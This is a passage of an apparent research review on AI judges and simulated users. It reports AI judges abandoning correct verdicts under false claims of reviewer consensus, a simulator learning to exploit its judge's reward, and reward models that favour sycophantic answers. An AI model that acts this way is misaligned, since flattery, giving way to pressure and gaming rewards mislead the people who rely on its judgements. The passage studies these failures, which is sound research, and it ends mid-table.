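A judge can also defer to the person who asks for its verdict. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) distinguishes conversations, in which a user rebuts the model's earlier answer, from evaluations, in which the model acts as a judge. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, combines the two by having a user challenge a judge's verdict. It tests nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on tasks such as deciding whether a text is toxic, unsafe or written by AI.

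Four of the challenges were scripted: mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, and a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. In another, a second model wrote a new argument after each reply. The researchers repeated the pressure for ten turns. The judges gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 5, and a change in score generally counted only if it was at least two points.

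| Challenge | Yes-or-no verdicts changed, turn 1 | Turn 10 | Scores changed, turn 1 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| False consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Arguments from another model | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Ordinary inconsistency explains only part of this. When the researchers repeated a question or changed it in ways that should not matter, the models changed their answers between 2% and 9% of the time on average. The claim about three reviewers had the strongest immediate effect, even though it included no argument.

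On the five datasets with known answers, 56% to 63% of the changes in verdict under the scripted challenges, including a version that mixed them, moved away from the correct answer. The share was 70% when another model wrote the arguments. Most changes can be for the worse even if a judge is no more likely to give way when it is right. If a judge is right on 60 items out of 100 and changes 30 verdicts at random, it would lose 18 correct verdicts and gain 12, so 60% of its changes would be for the worse and its accuracy would fall to 54%. The scripted challenges may have done little more than cause random changes of this kind.

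The rates are also higher than a developer should expect in normal use, because the researchers selected difficult items. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the scripted challenges changed verdicts less often, by 5 to 13 percentage points, but arguments from another model were about as effective as on the difficult items. The researchers did not test people under the same pressure, so it is unclear whether human judges would have changed their verdicts less often.

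Averaged over all tasks and kinds of pressure, Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts and GPT-5 kept 42%. The three most stable judges were the only ones that reasoned before answering in this experiment. Reasoning may have made them more stable, but other differences between the models could explain the result.

Most judges give one verdict and never hear an objection, so this kind of deference would rarely affect their labels. It matters more when a judge hears appeals, for example from someone whose post it has removed, or from another model acting for that person. A developer can partly predict which verdicts are likely to change when challenged by first asking several models to judge the same item. The smaller the majority among the nine judges before any challenge, the more likely they were to change their verdicts afterwards, with an average correlation of about 0.59 in absolute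 value.

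## How closely simulated users' ratings match those of real users

A judge trained on simulated-user feedback learns to favor whatever the simulator rewards, so the simulator has to rate answers as real users do, not only write like them. Most research has tested how closely the writing matches, but a few studies have also compared ratings.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from the customers of an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers recruited 451 people to play the role in 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks. Each participant then answered a survey that asked, among other things, whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was,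 and whether they would use it again.

Thirty-one language models then played the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Four of them, including UserLM-8b, had been fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation. The researchers combined six measures of similarity to people into one score from 0 to 100:

User-Sim Index = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)] / 6

The four D scores compare the customers' behaviour: their style, how they give information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each is an average over several features, such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

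100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how much the agent's success rate with simulated customers differs from its success rate with real ones. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the difference between the two rates at each level, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to levels with more tasks.

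Only Eval concerns ratings. People and models rated the same conversations, and the researchers converted every survey answer to a number between 0 and 1. Then

Eval = 100 × (1 − average absolute difference between the model's and the person's answers)

The table gives results for some of the simulators.

| Simulator | Eval | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|---|
| People compared with other people | 97.4 | 92.7 |
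| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.3 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 61.6 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the simulators, but still scored well below humans. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. The index rose only among the GPT models as general capability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, increased. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

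The index also poorly predicts how closely a simulator's ratings match those of real users. Claude 3 Haiku came 26th of the 31 on the index but had the best Eval score. Three of the four fine-tuned simulators, including UserLM-8b, rated less like people than any of the 27 prompted models. This is direct evidence that a model trained on users' messages won't necessarily rate like a user, although these models may simply have been too small to answer the survey well.

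An Eval score in the seventies means that the model's answers differed from the person's by about a quarter of the scale on average. That is a modest result, since a rater that always answered 3 on a five-point question would score 70 if people's answers were spread evenly. But the human score of 97.4 is probably not a fair target. On a question with three options, neighbouring answers are half the scale apart, so two people would have to choose the same option about 95% of the time to score that high. The figure more likely compares group averages, which differ much less than individual answers do.

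### Where simulated users are too positive

The paper's detailed results are for GPT-5.1, and Zhou and colleagues report that other models generally showed similar patterns. As a simulated user, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a question with only three options, a gap of 55% of the scale. Its rating for willingness to use the agent again was 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, and its overall score for the agent was higher by 18% of the scale. But it rated task success 0.15 points lower than people did, so the abstract overstates the pattern when it describes simulated users' feedback as "uniformly more positive" than people's.

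The difference may arise partly because participants used the agent themselves, while GPT-5.1 only read the finished conversation. Participants had to wait for the agent, search for details and answer its questions. They also saw its intermediate steps in the chat window, and some found its responses verbose as a result.

Another possible cause is family preference, since OpenAI made both GPT-5.1 and the agent it was rating. The Eval scores give little support to this explanation. The six GPT models averaged 73.9, between the Gemini models at 72.1 and the Claude models at 75.0. If OpenAI's models had strongly favoured OpenAI's agent, their ratings should have been further from people's than either other family's were. But Eval measures only the size of the errors, so a modest preference could go undetected.

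An assistant model, GPT-5, also screened the real users' conversations. It checked whether participants had played their roles and answered the survey properly, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. One researcher had checked a sample of 51 conversations by hand and judged 40 of them good, but GPT-5 rejected six of those 40. If it tended to reject people whose ratings differed from what it would have predicted, the remaining ratings would look more like a model's, and the true gap between real and simulated users would be larger than the reported one.

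For training a judge, the size of the positivity gap matters less than whether it is the same for every answer. Suppose real students would rate a candid answer about their essay 3.0 out of 5 and a flattering one 3.5. A simulator that adds 0.7 to both would still rate the flattering answer 0.5 higher. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on such differences, so the extra positivity would cancel out. If the simulator instead adds 0.5 to the candid answer and 0.9 to the flattering one, the difference between the two ratings grows to 0.9, and the judge learns to reward flattery more than the students do. Zhou and colleagues did not compare flattering and candid agents, so their results do not show which case is closer to the truth.

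A constant shift matters if the developer uses a fixed cut-off, for example treating every rating of 4 or more as approval. An agent that real users rate 3.5 would then pass with simulated users and fail with real ones.

### An easier customer

The simulators also behaved in ways that made the agent's job easier. People often sent fragments and gave details only when the agent asked. In one task, a participant typed just a name and postcode, while GPT-4o introduced itself in full sentences and explained that it did not remember the order number. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People were also more likely to call the agent useless when it failed, whereas simulators tended to suggest something else.

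The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. It did worse with the four fine-tuned simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

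Telling a simulator to act more like a person did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings, such as to reveal information gradually and show frustration after errors, and tested it on 50 tasks. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its rate of expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and it became less emotional even though it had been told to show frustration. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

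An automatic check of the outcome could not replace people's judgments. τ-bench gives the agent a point if the database ends in the expected state. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that earned no point as successful, though known errors in the benchmark's tasks may explain some of these disagreements.

### Ratings in SimulatorArena

*SimulatorArena* reports more favourable results. In its 909 conversations, 107 people used nine assistants to get help with a maths problem or to write a document, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each user in a new conversation with the same assistant.

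GPT-4o also rated the assistant in a separate step. It read the finished conversation and scored the assistant by the same criteria that people had used. This is closer to assistant-generated feedback than to simulated-user feedback, because GPT-4o rated the conversation as an outside reader, not as the user, and the simulator affected the score only through the conversation it produced.

The researchers tried several versions of the simulator. The simplest was told what the user wanted and wrote each message without reasoning first. The "task only" version in the table had the same information but reasoned before each message. Others were also given a profile of how the user wrote and interacted, what they knew about the maths or what they wanted in the document. The table gives rank correlations between the simulator's ratings and real users' ratings. In the grouped results, each of the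 27 points is the average for one assistant at one level of difficulty or on one type of document.

| Information given to the simulator | Maths, 27 groups | Maths, single conversations | Documents, 27 groups | Documents, single conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Task and message length | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Task and interaction style | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
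| Task and full profile | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

In the best-known result, giving the simulator a suitable profile raised the agreement between its ratings and real users' ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. But in document writing, telling the simulator how long its messages should be worked as well as giving it the full profile. Simulators that wrote more like real users also did not always give ratings closer to theirs.

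GPT-4o wrote each profile after reading the real conversation that the simulator would re-enact. The profile could include how the user had reacted to that same assistant, such as whether they gave feedback or expressed frustration. A developer simulating a new user has no such conversation, so these correlations are probably higher than they should expect in practice.

For single conversations, no version of the simulator had a correlation with real users' ratings above 0.38 in maths or 0.34 in document writing. The grouped correlations are much higher because averaging about 16 conversations per group cancels much of the randomness in individual ratings. Part of that randomness comes from the real users. When two people used the same assistant on the same document topic, their ratings differed 78.5% of the time, and by more than one point 41.9% of the time. Even a perfect simulator of the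 average user would therefore correlate only modestly with individual users' ratings.

Random errors of this kind matter less to a judge than systematic ones, which correlations can't always reveal. If a rater scored every assistant exactly one point higher than people did, its ratings would still correlate perfectly with theirs. *SimulatorArena* shows some sign of such inflation. People gave GPT-4o mini's maths tutoring an average of 7.56, while the benchmark's simulated users later led to an average rating of 8.56. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of problems.

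The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the original human conversations, to separate rating errors from simulation errors. Its grouped ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 in maths and 0.89 in document writing. With simulated conversations, the correlations were at best 0.77 and 0.70 when GPT-4o was the simulator and had a user profile. In document writing, at least, the simulated conversations seem to have caused more of the disagreement than the rating did.

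The researchers also checked the raters for self-preference. GPT-4o gave its own maths tutoring the highest average score, but three of the other raters also scored GPT-4o's tutoring highest, and the researchers concluded that none of the five models favoured itself. This test compares averages, so it could miss a small bias.

### Predicting one person's judgements

The low correlations for single conversations raise the question of whether a model can learn a particular rater's taste. *PERSONAJUDGE*, presented at SIGDIAL 2026, a conference on dialogue research, tested this with 32 trained annotators. They judged pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and each made 100 judgements per task. For each person and task, He and colleagues drew the model's examples from 40 of the judgements and tested it on the other 60. The model first predicted whether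 the person would have a preference, and then which answer they would prefer.

The gains already mentioned, 9.9 points for harmlessness and 5.8 for helpfulness, came from the recommended setting. The average gains over all 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information were only 2.8 and 1.4 points. Adding the person's spoken reasons helped most. Adding records of what people clicked on and how long they looked at it made predictions worse than they were with the judgements alone, at least in the raw form the researchers used.

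He and colleagues also looked at the 20% to 23% of items on which a person had disagreed with the majority. A model that always predicted the majority view would get all of these wrong. Models given examples of the person's judgements predicted that person's answers correctly about 36% of the time. Choosing at random among the three options (A, B and neutral) would be right 33% of the time, so the models captured very little of how these people differed from the majority.

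People were harder to simulate if they often disagreed with others or often chose neutral when judging helpfulness. Simulated ratings may therefore represent typical users better than unusual ones, even when the model has examples from each person. The annotators were judging other people's conversations, so the study does not directly test user simulation. It still suggests that a developer who wants personal ratings should collect each person's past judgements and reasons, which are more expensive to collect than a written profile.

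### Behaviours that simulators miss or invent

A simulator can match users on average and still leave out whole groups of them. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared the range of behaviour rather than the average. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with a fixed assistant.

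For every real and simulated conversation, a language model described how the user made requests, responded, gave background and communicated, and labelled each message's purpose, such as informing or asking. Another model turned these descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar behaviour had similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorted the conversations into 500 clusters. People who saw three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, found the odd one out 86.7% of the time, so the clusters reflected differences that people could recognize.

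Let P(c) be the share of real conversations in cluster c, Q(c) the share of simulated ones, and M(c) the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart the distributions are:

divergence = ½ Σ P(c) log[P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log[Q(c) / M(c)]

The divergence is zero when both groups fill the clusters in the same proportions. Two sets of real users with similar goals had a divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246, and the best for writing, UserLM-8b, had 0.411. UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the test data, so its result may overstate how closely it matches real users.

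In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some critical behaviour, such as rejecting a proposed solution and asking for an alternative. It rarely produced the terse, businesslike messages and direct orders that real users wrote. It also added behaviour that real users rarely showed, such as enthusiastic thanks, greetings and goodbyes.

If a developer infers ratings from simulated users' messages and counts thanks as approval, a simulator that routinely thanks the assistant would record approval for answers that a real user would have accepted without comment. As with the survey ratings, this would distort a judge's preferences only if some kinds of answer drew more of these extra thanks than others.

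Combining different simulators narrowed the gap. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each played a random share of the users, the divergence for coding fell to 0.226. Pairing Gemini with UserLM-8b lowered the divergence for writing to 0.401, slightly better than UserLM-8b alone. Pairing simulators that behaved similarly did not reduce the divergence, and even the best pairs remained far from real users.

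How realistic a simulator appears also depends on the test. HumanLM-opinion came last on the User-Sim Index, but its divergence on coding was 0.247, almost equal to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The two studies used different tasks, assistants and measures, so a developer should not assume that a simulator validated for shopping will work for programming. Neither result shows how a simulator rates answers, since Mehri and colleagues measured only behaviour.

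### How assistant bias enters the user's role

An assistant model prompted to play a user stays as polite and cooperative as it was trained to be, which would explain both the invented thanks and the patience with a failing agent. The same training also shaped what the model treats as a good answer, so when it rates answers as the user, it may give high ratings to answers like its own.

A small, preliminary experiment by Mehri and colleagues supports the first part of this explanation. On writing tasks, the base version of Qwen3.5 4B behaved more like real users than the version with further training did. The experiment used one model and did not test ratings.

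Training a simulator on people's messages should reduce these habits, but the training method can bring an assistant's preferences back in. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained Qwen3 8B to write messages that a judge could not tell from a real user's. They call the method Turing-RL, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. It has three steps:

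1. The model first learns to imitate real users' messages. Each comes with a line of reasoning that might have led to it, written by Qwen3 8B.
2. It then writes four possible replies for a user whose earlier messages it has seen.
3. A much larger assistant model, Qwen3.5-397B, compares each reply with what the user really wrote. It gives a score s from 1, if the real message seems more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the simulated one does.

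The reward is

reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 was added because early versions of the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than real users' replies. Without the cap, the simulator could increase its reward by exaggerating whatever features the judge rated as human.

The judge never rates an assistant's answer in this method, but its preferences still affect the simulated user. Suppose three of the simulator's replies score 4 and a fourth scores 5 only because it thanks the assistant. Training uses GRPO, which compares rewards within the group, so the thankful reply gets an advantage of about 1.7 and becomes more likely. If the judge repeats this error often, the simulator will learn to be too grateful. The cap does not prevent this, because the score never exceeds 5. The judge is somewhat protected from such errors because it sees the real message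 and the user's history, which show how this person normally writes.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the judge's biases and that the simulator may learn to exploit flaws the judge misses. They also found that the judge, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote wordy, hedged messages typical of an assistant when it played the user. It could still judge realism well, since recognizing a realistic message may be easier than writing one, but the finding is a reason to check the results with people.

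In a test with 360 participants, each person saw a user's history and chose which of two messages, one real and one simulated, that user had written. In the chat conversations, participants chose the Turing-RL message over the real one 57% of the time (95% confidence interval 52% to 62%). The figure was 49% for a model trained only to imitate users and 50% for one trained to match the content of their messages. On Reddit discussions, participants chose the Turing-RL message 50% of the time, about the same as for the content-matching model.

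The training therefore made messages more convincing to people in chat, not only to the judge. A perfect imitation would win 50% of the time, so a 57% win rate means the simulator's messages fit readers' idea of the user slightly better than the user's own messages do. A simulator that exaggerates what people expect of users could also do so in its ratings, but the study did not ask it to rate anything.

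## What happened when simulated-user feedback was used for training

Some newer simulators rate the assistant as they talk to it, and a developer can use those ratings directly as a training reward. In the main test, the assistant improved about as much as it did with an outside judge, with less than half the computation. But the simulator had learned from ratings written by an assistant model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of simulated-user feedback from those of assistant feedback. It also didn't measure self-preference or sycophancy.

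### A simulator that rates each answer

Tarek Naous, the lead author of *Flipping the Dialogue*, returned to the idea of user models as judges a year later. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a hidden evaluation of the assistant's last answer before each new user message. It has five parts:

- a private thought in the user's voice
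- whether the assistant followed the instruction (yes, no or partially)
- a rating from 1 to 5
- a reaction (critique, praise or neutral)
- a summary of the feedback in two to five words, left empty if the reaction is neutral

The simulator learns

P(evaluation, message | conversation) = P(evaluation | conversation) × P(message | evaluation, conversation)

The simulated user rates the answer first, and the rating influences what it writes. A simulated user that gives a 2 is more likely to complain than one that gives a 5.

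The messages came from WildChat, whose users did not rate each answer, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 238,636 evaluations. For each one, it inferred what the user probably thought from the conversation, including the user's actual next message. It labelled about 14% of the reactions as critique, 1% as praise and 85% as neutral. The researchers then fine-tuned base versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, to produce both the evaluations and the messages.

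The trained simulator must rate an answer before the user replies, whereas Gemini could see the reply, so Gemini's labels contain a little hindsight. In one example, the user tries the assistant's code and pastes in an error message, and Gemini rated the answer 1. To give the same rating, the simulator would have to predict that the code would fail.

### Agreement with people's ratings

Each simulator read the 909 real conversations in *SimulatorArena* and rated every answer. The researchers then correlated its average rating for each conversation with the person's overall rating. They repeated the test with simulators built from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The table compares each trained simulator with the assistant version of the same model, prompted to play the user.

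| Model | Prompted | Trained | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.295 | 0.401 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.343 | 0.383 | 0.04 | 0.725 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 0.398 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.339 | 0.386 | 0.05 | 0.400 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the gains were significant for the two smaller models in each family but not for the largest. Among the Gemma models, the significant gains came from document writing, and no model improved significantly in maths.

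All six trained simulators reached a correlation of about 0.38 to 0.40, regardless of size, and the largest prompted model in each family was nearly as good. Training seems to have mainly helped the small models. The trained simulators' similar scores could be due to randomness in individual people's ratings or to a limit in Gemini's labels. Naous and colleagues do not report how well Gemini predicted these ratings, so it is unclear whether the simulators were better or worse than their teacher.

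The reference ratings for the held-out WildChat conversations also came from Gemini. The 27B simulator's ratings correlated with them at 0.45, compared with 0.49 for Gemini when prompted to play the user. This test measures how well the simulator learned Gemini's ratings, and it gives Gemini an advantage.

The private thought did not make the ratings more accurate on this test. Ratings from a 12B simulator trained to write only a rating before each message correlated at 0.45 with the references, compared with 0.43 for the full version. The other parts of the evaluation made the simulator's messages more like real users', which matters less to a developer who only wants a judge.

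The simulators also often failed to criticize the assistant when the real user had. The 27B version criticized it in 56% of those turns, compared with 61% for a version trained only to write messages and 60% for an assistant model prompted to play the user. Naous and colleagues suggest that writing a thought before the message makes the simulator more cautious.

### Using the ratings as a reward

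To test the ratings as a training reward, the researchers trained a small assistant, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, in conversations with the 4B Gemma simulators. Each conversation began with a real user's message, followed by up to two simulated user messages. The researchers generated eight versions of each conversation and used GRPO to make the assistant's behaviour in the higher-rated versions more likely. The reward was the average rating over the conversation, given either by the simulator or by an outside judge, Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct.

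The researchers then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real users. Each task has a checklist of about ten to twelve requirements, and the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check which ones each answer met.

| Simulator | Source of reward | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | – | 28.78% ± 0.17 |
| Prompted | Outside judge | 5.26 | 39.79% ± 0.70 |
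| Prompted | Its own ratings | 2.10 | 40.52% ± 0.24 |
| Trained to write messages only | Outside judge | 5.29 | 40.59% ± 0.19 |
| Trained with evaluations | Outside judge | 5.48 | 41.08% ± 0.97 |
| Trained with evaluations | Its own ratings | 2.45 | 41.44% ± 0.63 |

With the fully trained simulator, its own ratings and the outside judge's gave almost the same result, differing by 0.36 points. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the spreads in the table, is about 0.67. The spreads come from sampling each trained assistant's answers three times. They do not include variation between training runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

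The prompted simulator's own ratings raised the score by 11.7 points, nearly as much as the 12.7-point gain from the fully trained simulator's ratings. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on training the simulator on users' messages, or on Gemini's labels.

The saving in computation is clearer. Using the trained simulator's own ratings cut computation by 55%, and using the prompted simulator's cut it by 60%, because the 14B judge no longer had to process every answer. These figures cover the assistant's training but not producing Gemini's labels or training the simulator, which are each done only once.

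Ratings from a smaller outside judge, Qwen 2.5 3B, were a poor substitute for the simulated user's own ratings. With this judge, the assistant met only 34.8% of the checklist items when it trained with the full simulator. This does not show that rating as a user works better than rating as an outsider, because the judge and the simulator were different models. A fairer comparison would use Gemma 3 4B in both roles.

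### An assistant wrote the user's ratings

The simulated users' ratings were indirectly assistant-generated feedback, because Gemini inferred each rating from what the user typed and from its own view of the answer's quality. A complaint gave Gemini real evidence about whether the user was satisfied. In the 85% of cases with a neutral reaction, the user's next message provided little such evidence, so the rating depended more on Gemini's judgement.

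One example in Gemini's instructions shows how its judgment could override the user's. A user asks for a script using awk, and the assistant writes one using grep instead. The user replies that it works and asks how to run it every night. Gemini is told to give a rating of 3 because the assistant ignored part of the request. This user seems content, though a careful evaluator might well give the same rating.

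Gemini's instructions also limited the private thought to what an ordinary person could notice at a glance, and ruled out "deep factual verification". This makes the simulated user more realistic, but it removes one of the main advantages of an assistant's labels. For the student's essay about using ten per cent of the brain, the simulated student would check whether the answer did what they asked, not whether the claim was true, so the flattering answer could easily earn a 5. The labels may therefore reflect the assistant's preferences and still miss the factual errors that a user would miss.

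Gemini also graded the finished assistants. If it gives higher ratings to certain habits, it could have passed them on through its ratings and then rewarded them in the test. The near tie with the Qwen judge suggests that this did not give the simulator's ratings a large advantage, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. Only the comparison with *SimulatorArena* used human ratings.

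Turing-RL depends on an assistant in a similar way, and Wang and colleagues recommend a closer analysis of where that assistant and people disagree.

Even if Naous and colleagues had used human ratings throughout, their results would not reveal either bias. WildBench's checklists test whether an answer meets specific requirements, and a flattering answer can meet most of them. The training method, GRPO, also hides one kind of family preference. It compares the assistant's answers only with each other, so if a judge gave them all the same bonus for familiar style, training would not change. A bonus for flattery would change it, because some answers flatter more than others.

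### Changing only the simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, studied how the choice of simulator affects the assistant trained with it. They built four simulators from Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct. Three were prompted: a basic version, one that began with a real user's message, and one that was also given a random persona, such as an impatient user. They fine-tuned the fourth on the user messages in WildChat.

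Each simulator talked to its own copy of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct for up to five turns. Two outside judges, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.1, scored every conversation from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward. The judges and their instructions stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tests the simulated users' behaviour, not their ratings.

On WildBench, a panel of three different judges found that the assistants met these shares of the checklist items:

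| Simulator used in training | Checklist items met |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.1% |
| Prompted, basic | 53.6% |
| Prompted, real first message | 56.6% |
| Prompted, real first message and persona | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on users' messages | 61.5% |

A larger fine-tuned simulator, with 32 billion parameters, raised the result to 64.8%. Replacing the prompted simulator with a larger, newer model made no significant difference.

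The assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator learned mainly to deal with that simulator. When that simulator played the user, the judges gave this assistant 88.5 out of 100 and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 88.7. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the scores were 72.9 and 82.5, respectively. A developer who tests an assistant only with the simulator used to train it could miss this difference.

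Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants at once. For at least five turns, participants chose the better answer each time, and the conversation continued from there.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned simulator against untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
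| Fine-tuned simulator against basic prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |
| Basic prompted simulator against untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |

This is the best evidence that training simulators on users' messages has practical value. The people in the test did not know how the assistants differed, and the same judges supplied the reward for both trained assistants. But the researchers tested only the weakest prompted simulator with people, and better prompted simulators would probably have narrowed the gap.

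Naous and colleagues found a much smaller advantage. With the same outside judge, their simulator trained only to write messages beat the prompted one by 0.8 points on WildBench, compared with 4.9 points in the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues' study. Shorter conversations may be part of the reason. Naous and colleagues stopped after three turns, while Suh and colleagues found that the gap between their assistants grew in later turns when the fine-tuned simulator played the user. Naous and colleagues also used smaller models.

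Suh and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and their results don't rule it out. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the basic prompted simulator by the widest margins in creative writing, role play and editing. It was not significantly better than the untrained assistant in numerical accuracy or code correctness. Participants judged its answers immediately, and one called them "more personal and natural". That could describe better help with a personal statement or a more pleasing manner, and a win rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

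### Labels from fourteen personas

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) did train a judging system on simulated users' scores. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, they wrote descriptions of 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. A language model played these personas and scored 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback. Ten prompted judges also scored each answer, each on one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. The researchers then trained a function f to predict the persona's score from the ten judges' scores by minimizing

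average of [f(J₁, …, J₁₀) − persona's score]²

The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in the personas' scores that the predictions explained. A small neural network reached 0.578, compared with 0.498 for the plain average of the ten judges and 0.353 for the best single judge.

The researchers also changed the source of the labels. With a second kind of function that was about as accurate, R² was 0.575 when a random persona scored each answer, 0.625 when GPT-4 supplied the scores, and 0.695 when the target was the average of all 14 personas. This resembles a comparison of simulated-user and assistant-generated labels, but R² measures only how predictable the labels are. A labeller that always rewarded flattery would be highly predictable if one of the ten judges detected flattery. Averaging the personas' scores also makes the target easier to predict because it removes much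 of the disagreement between them, but it discards their individual preferences.

In another test, more relevant to bias, the trained function largely compensated when the researchers distorted the ten judges' scores. When the researchers distorted the personas' scores instead, random errors did limited harm, but systematic distortions did more. R² could fall below 0.40 when half of the personas were affected. Combining several judges therefore offers little protection against systematic bias in the labels.

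The harmlessness and honesty judges also ranked among the least useful for predicting the scores. Sprejer and colleagues say the ranking shows what people value, although no people took part. They acknowledge that using simulated labels to train a system of language-model judges is circular and recommend checking it against a small set of human ratings.

### The closest recent comparisons

A literature search found no study that trained judges on simulated-user labels and on assistant-written labels for the same answers and then measured both self-preference and sycophancy. Some work from 2026 covers parts of the question.

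*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) directly measured sycophancy in a reward model trained on assistant-written labels. Google's Gemma produced the labels by choosing between answers according to the constitution for Anthropic's Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model then learned from these labels how much weight to give each item in a rubric. It gave sycophancy a positive weight, so more sycophantic answers scored higher. The labels were biased toward sycophancy despite the written rule against it. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty, which reduced the effect of a user's stated opinion but did not remove it. The study did not include a judge trained on simulated users' labels for comparison.

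The way developers choose the preferred answers can also affect sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compared versions of Tülu 3 8B after preference training. Sycophancy fell slightly after training on the model's original data, in which a GPT judge had picked the better answers from a pool of models. It more than doubled after training on data that always treated a strong model's answer as better than a weak one's. The strong model was probably more sycophantic, so the training may have rewarded sycophancy along with the model's other qualities. The datasets contained different answers and researchers labelled them differently, so the difference in sycophancy can't be attributed to the GPT judge alone.

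*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) uses simulated users differently. An assistant drafts several answers and predicts how the user would reply to each. A simulated user then replies to the drafts the assistant discarded, and the assistant learns to predict those replies. This provides feedback on answers the user never saw, but the paper doesn't compare sources of feedback either.

### An experiment that could settle the question

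A decisive experiment would start with real users' questions and two answers to each. Four types of labeller would choose the better answer in each pair: an assistant acting as an outside evaluator, the same assistant playing the user, a simulator trained on users' messages, and the people who asked the questions. Researchers would then train a separate judge on each set of labels, using the same loss function and settings.

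| Labels compared | What differs |
|---|---|
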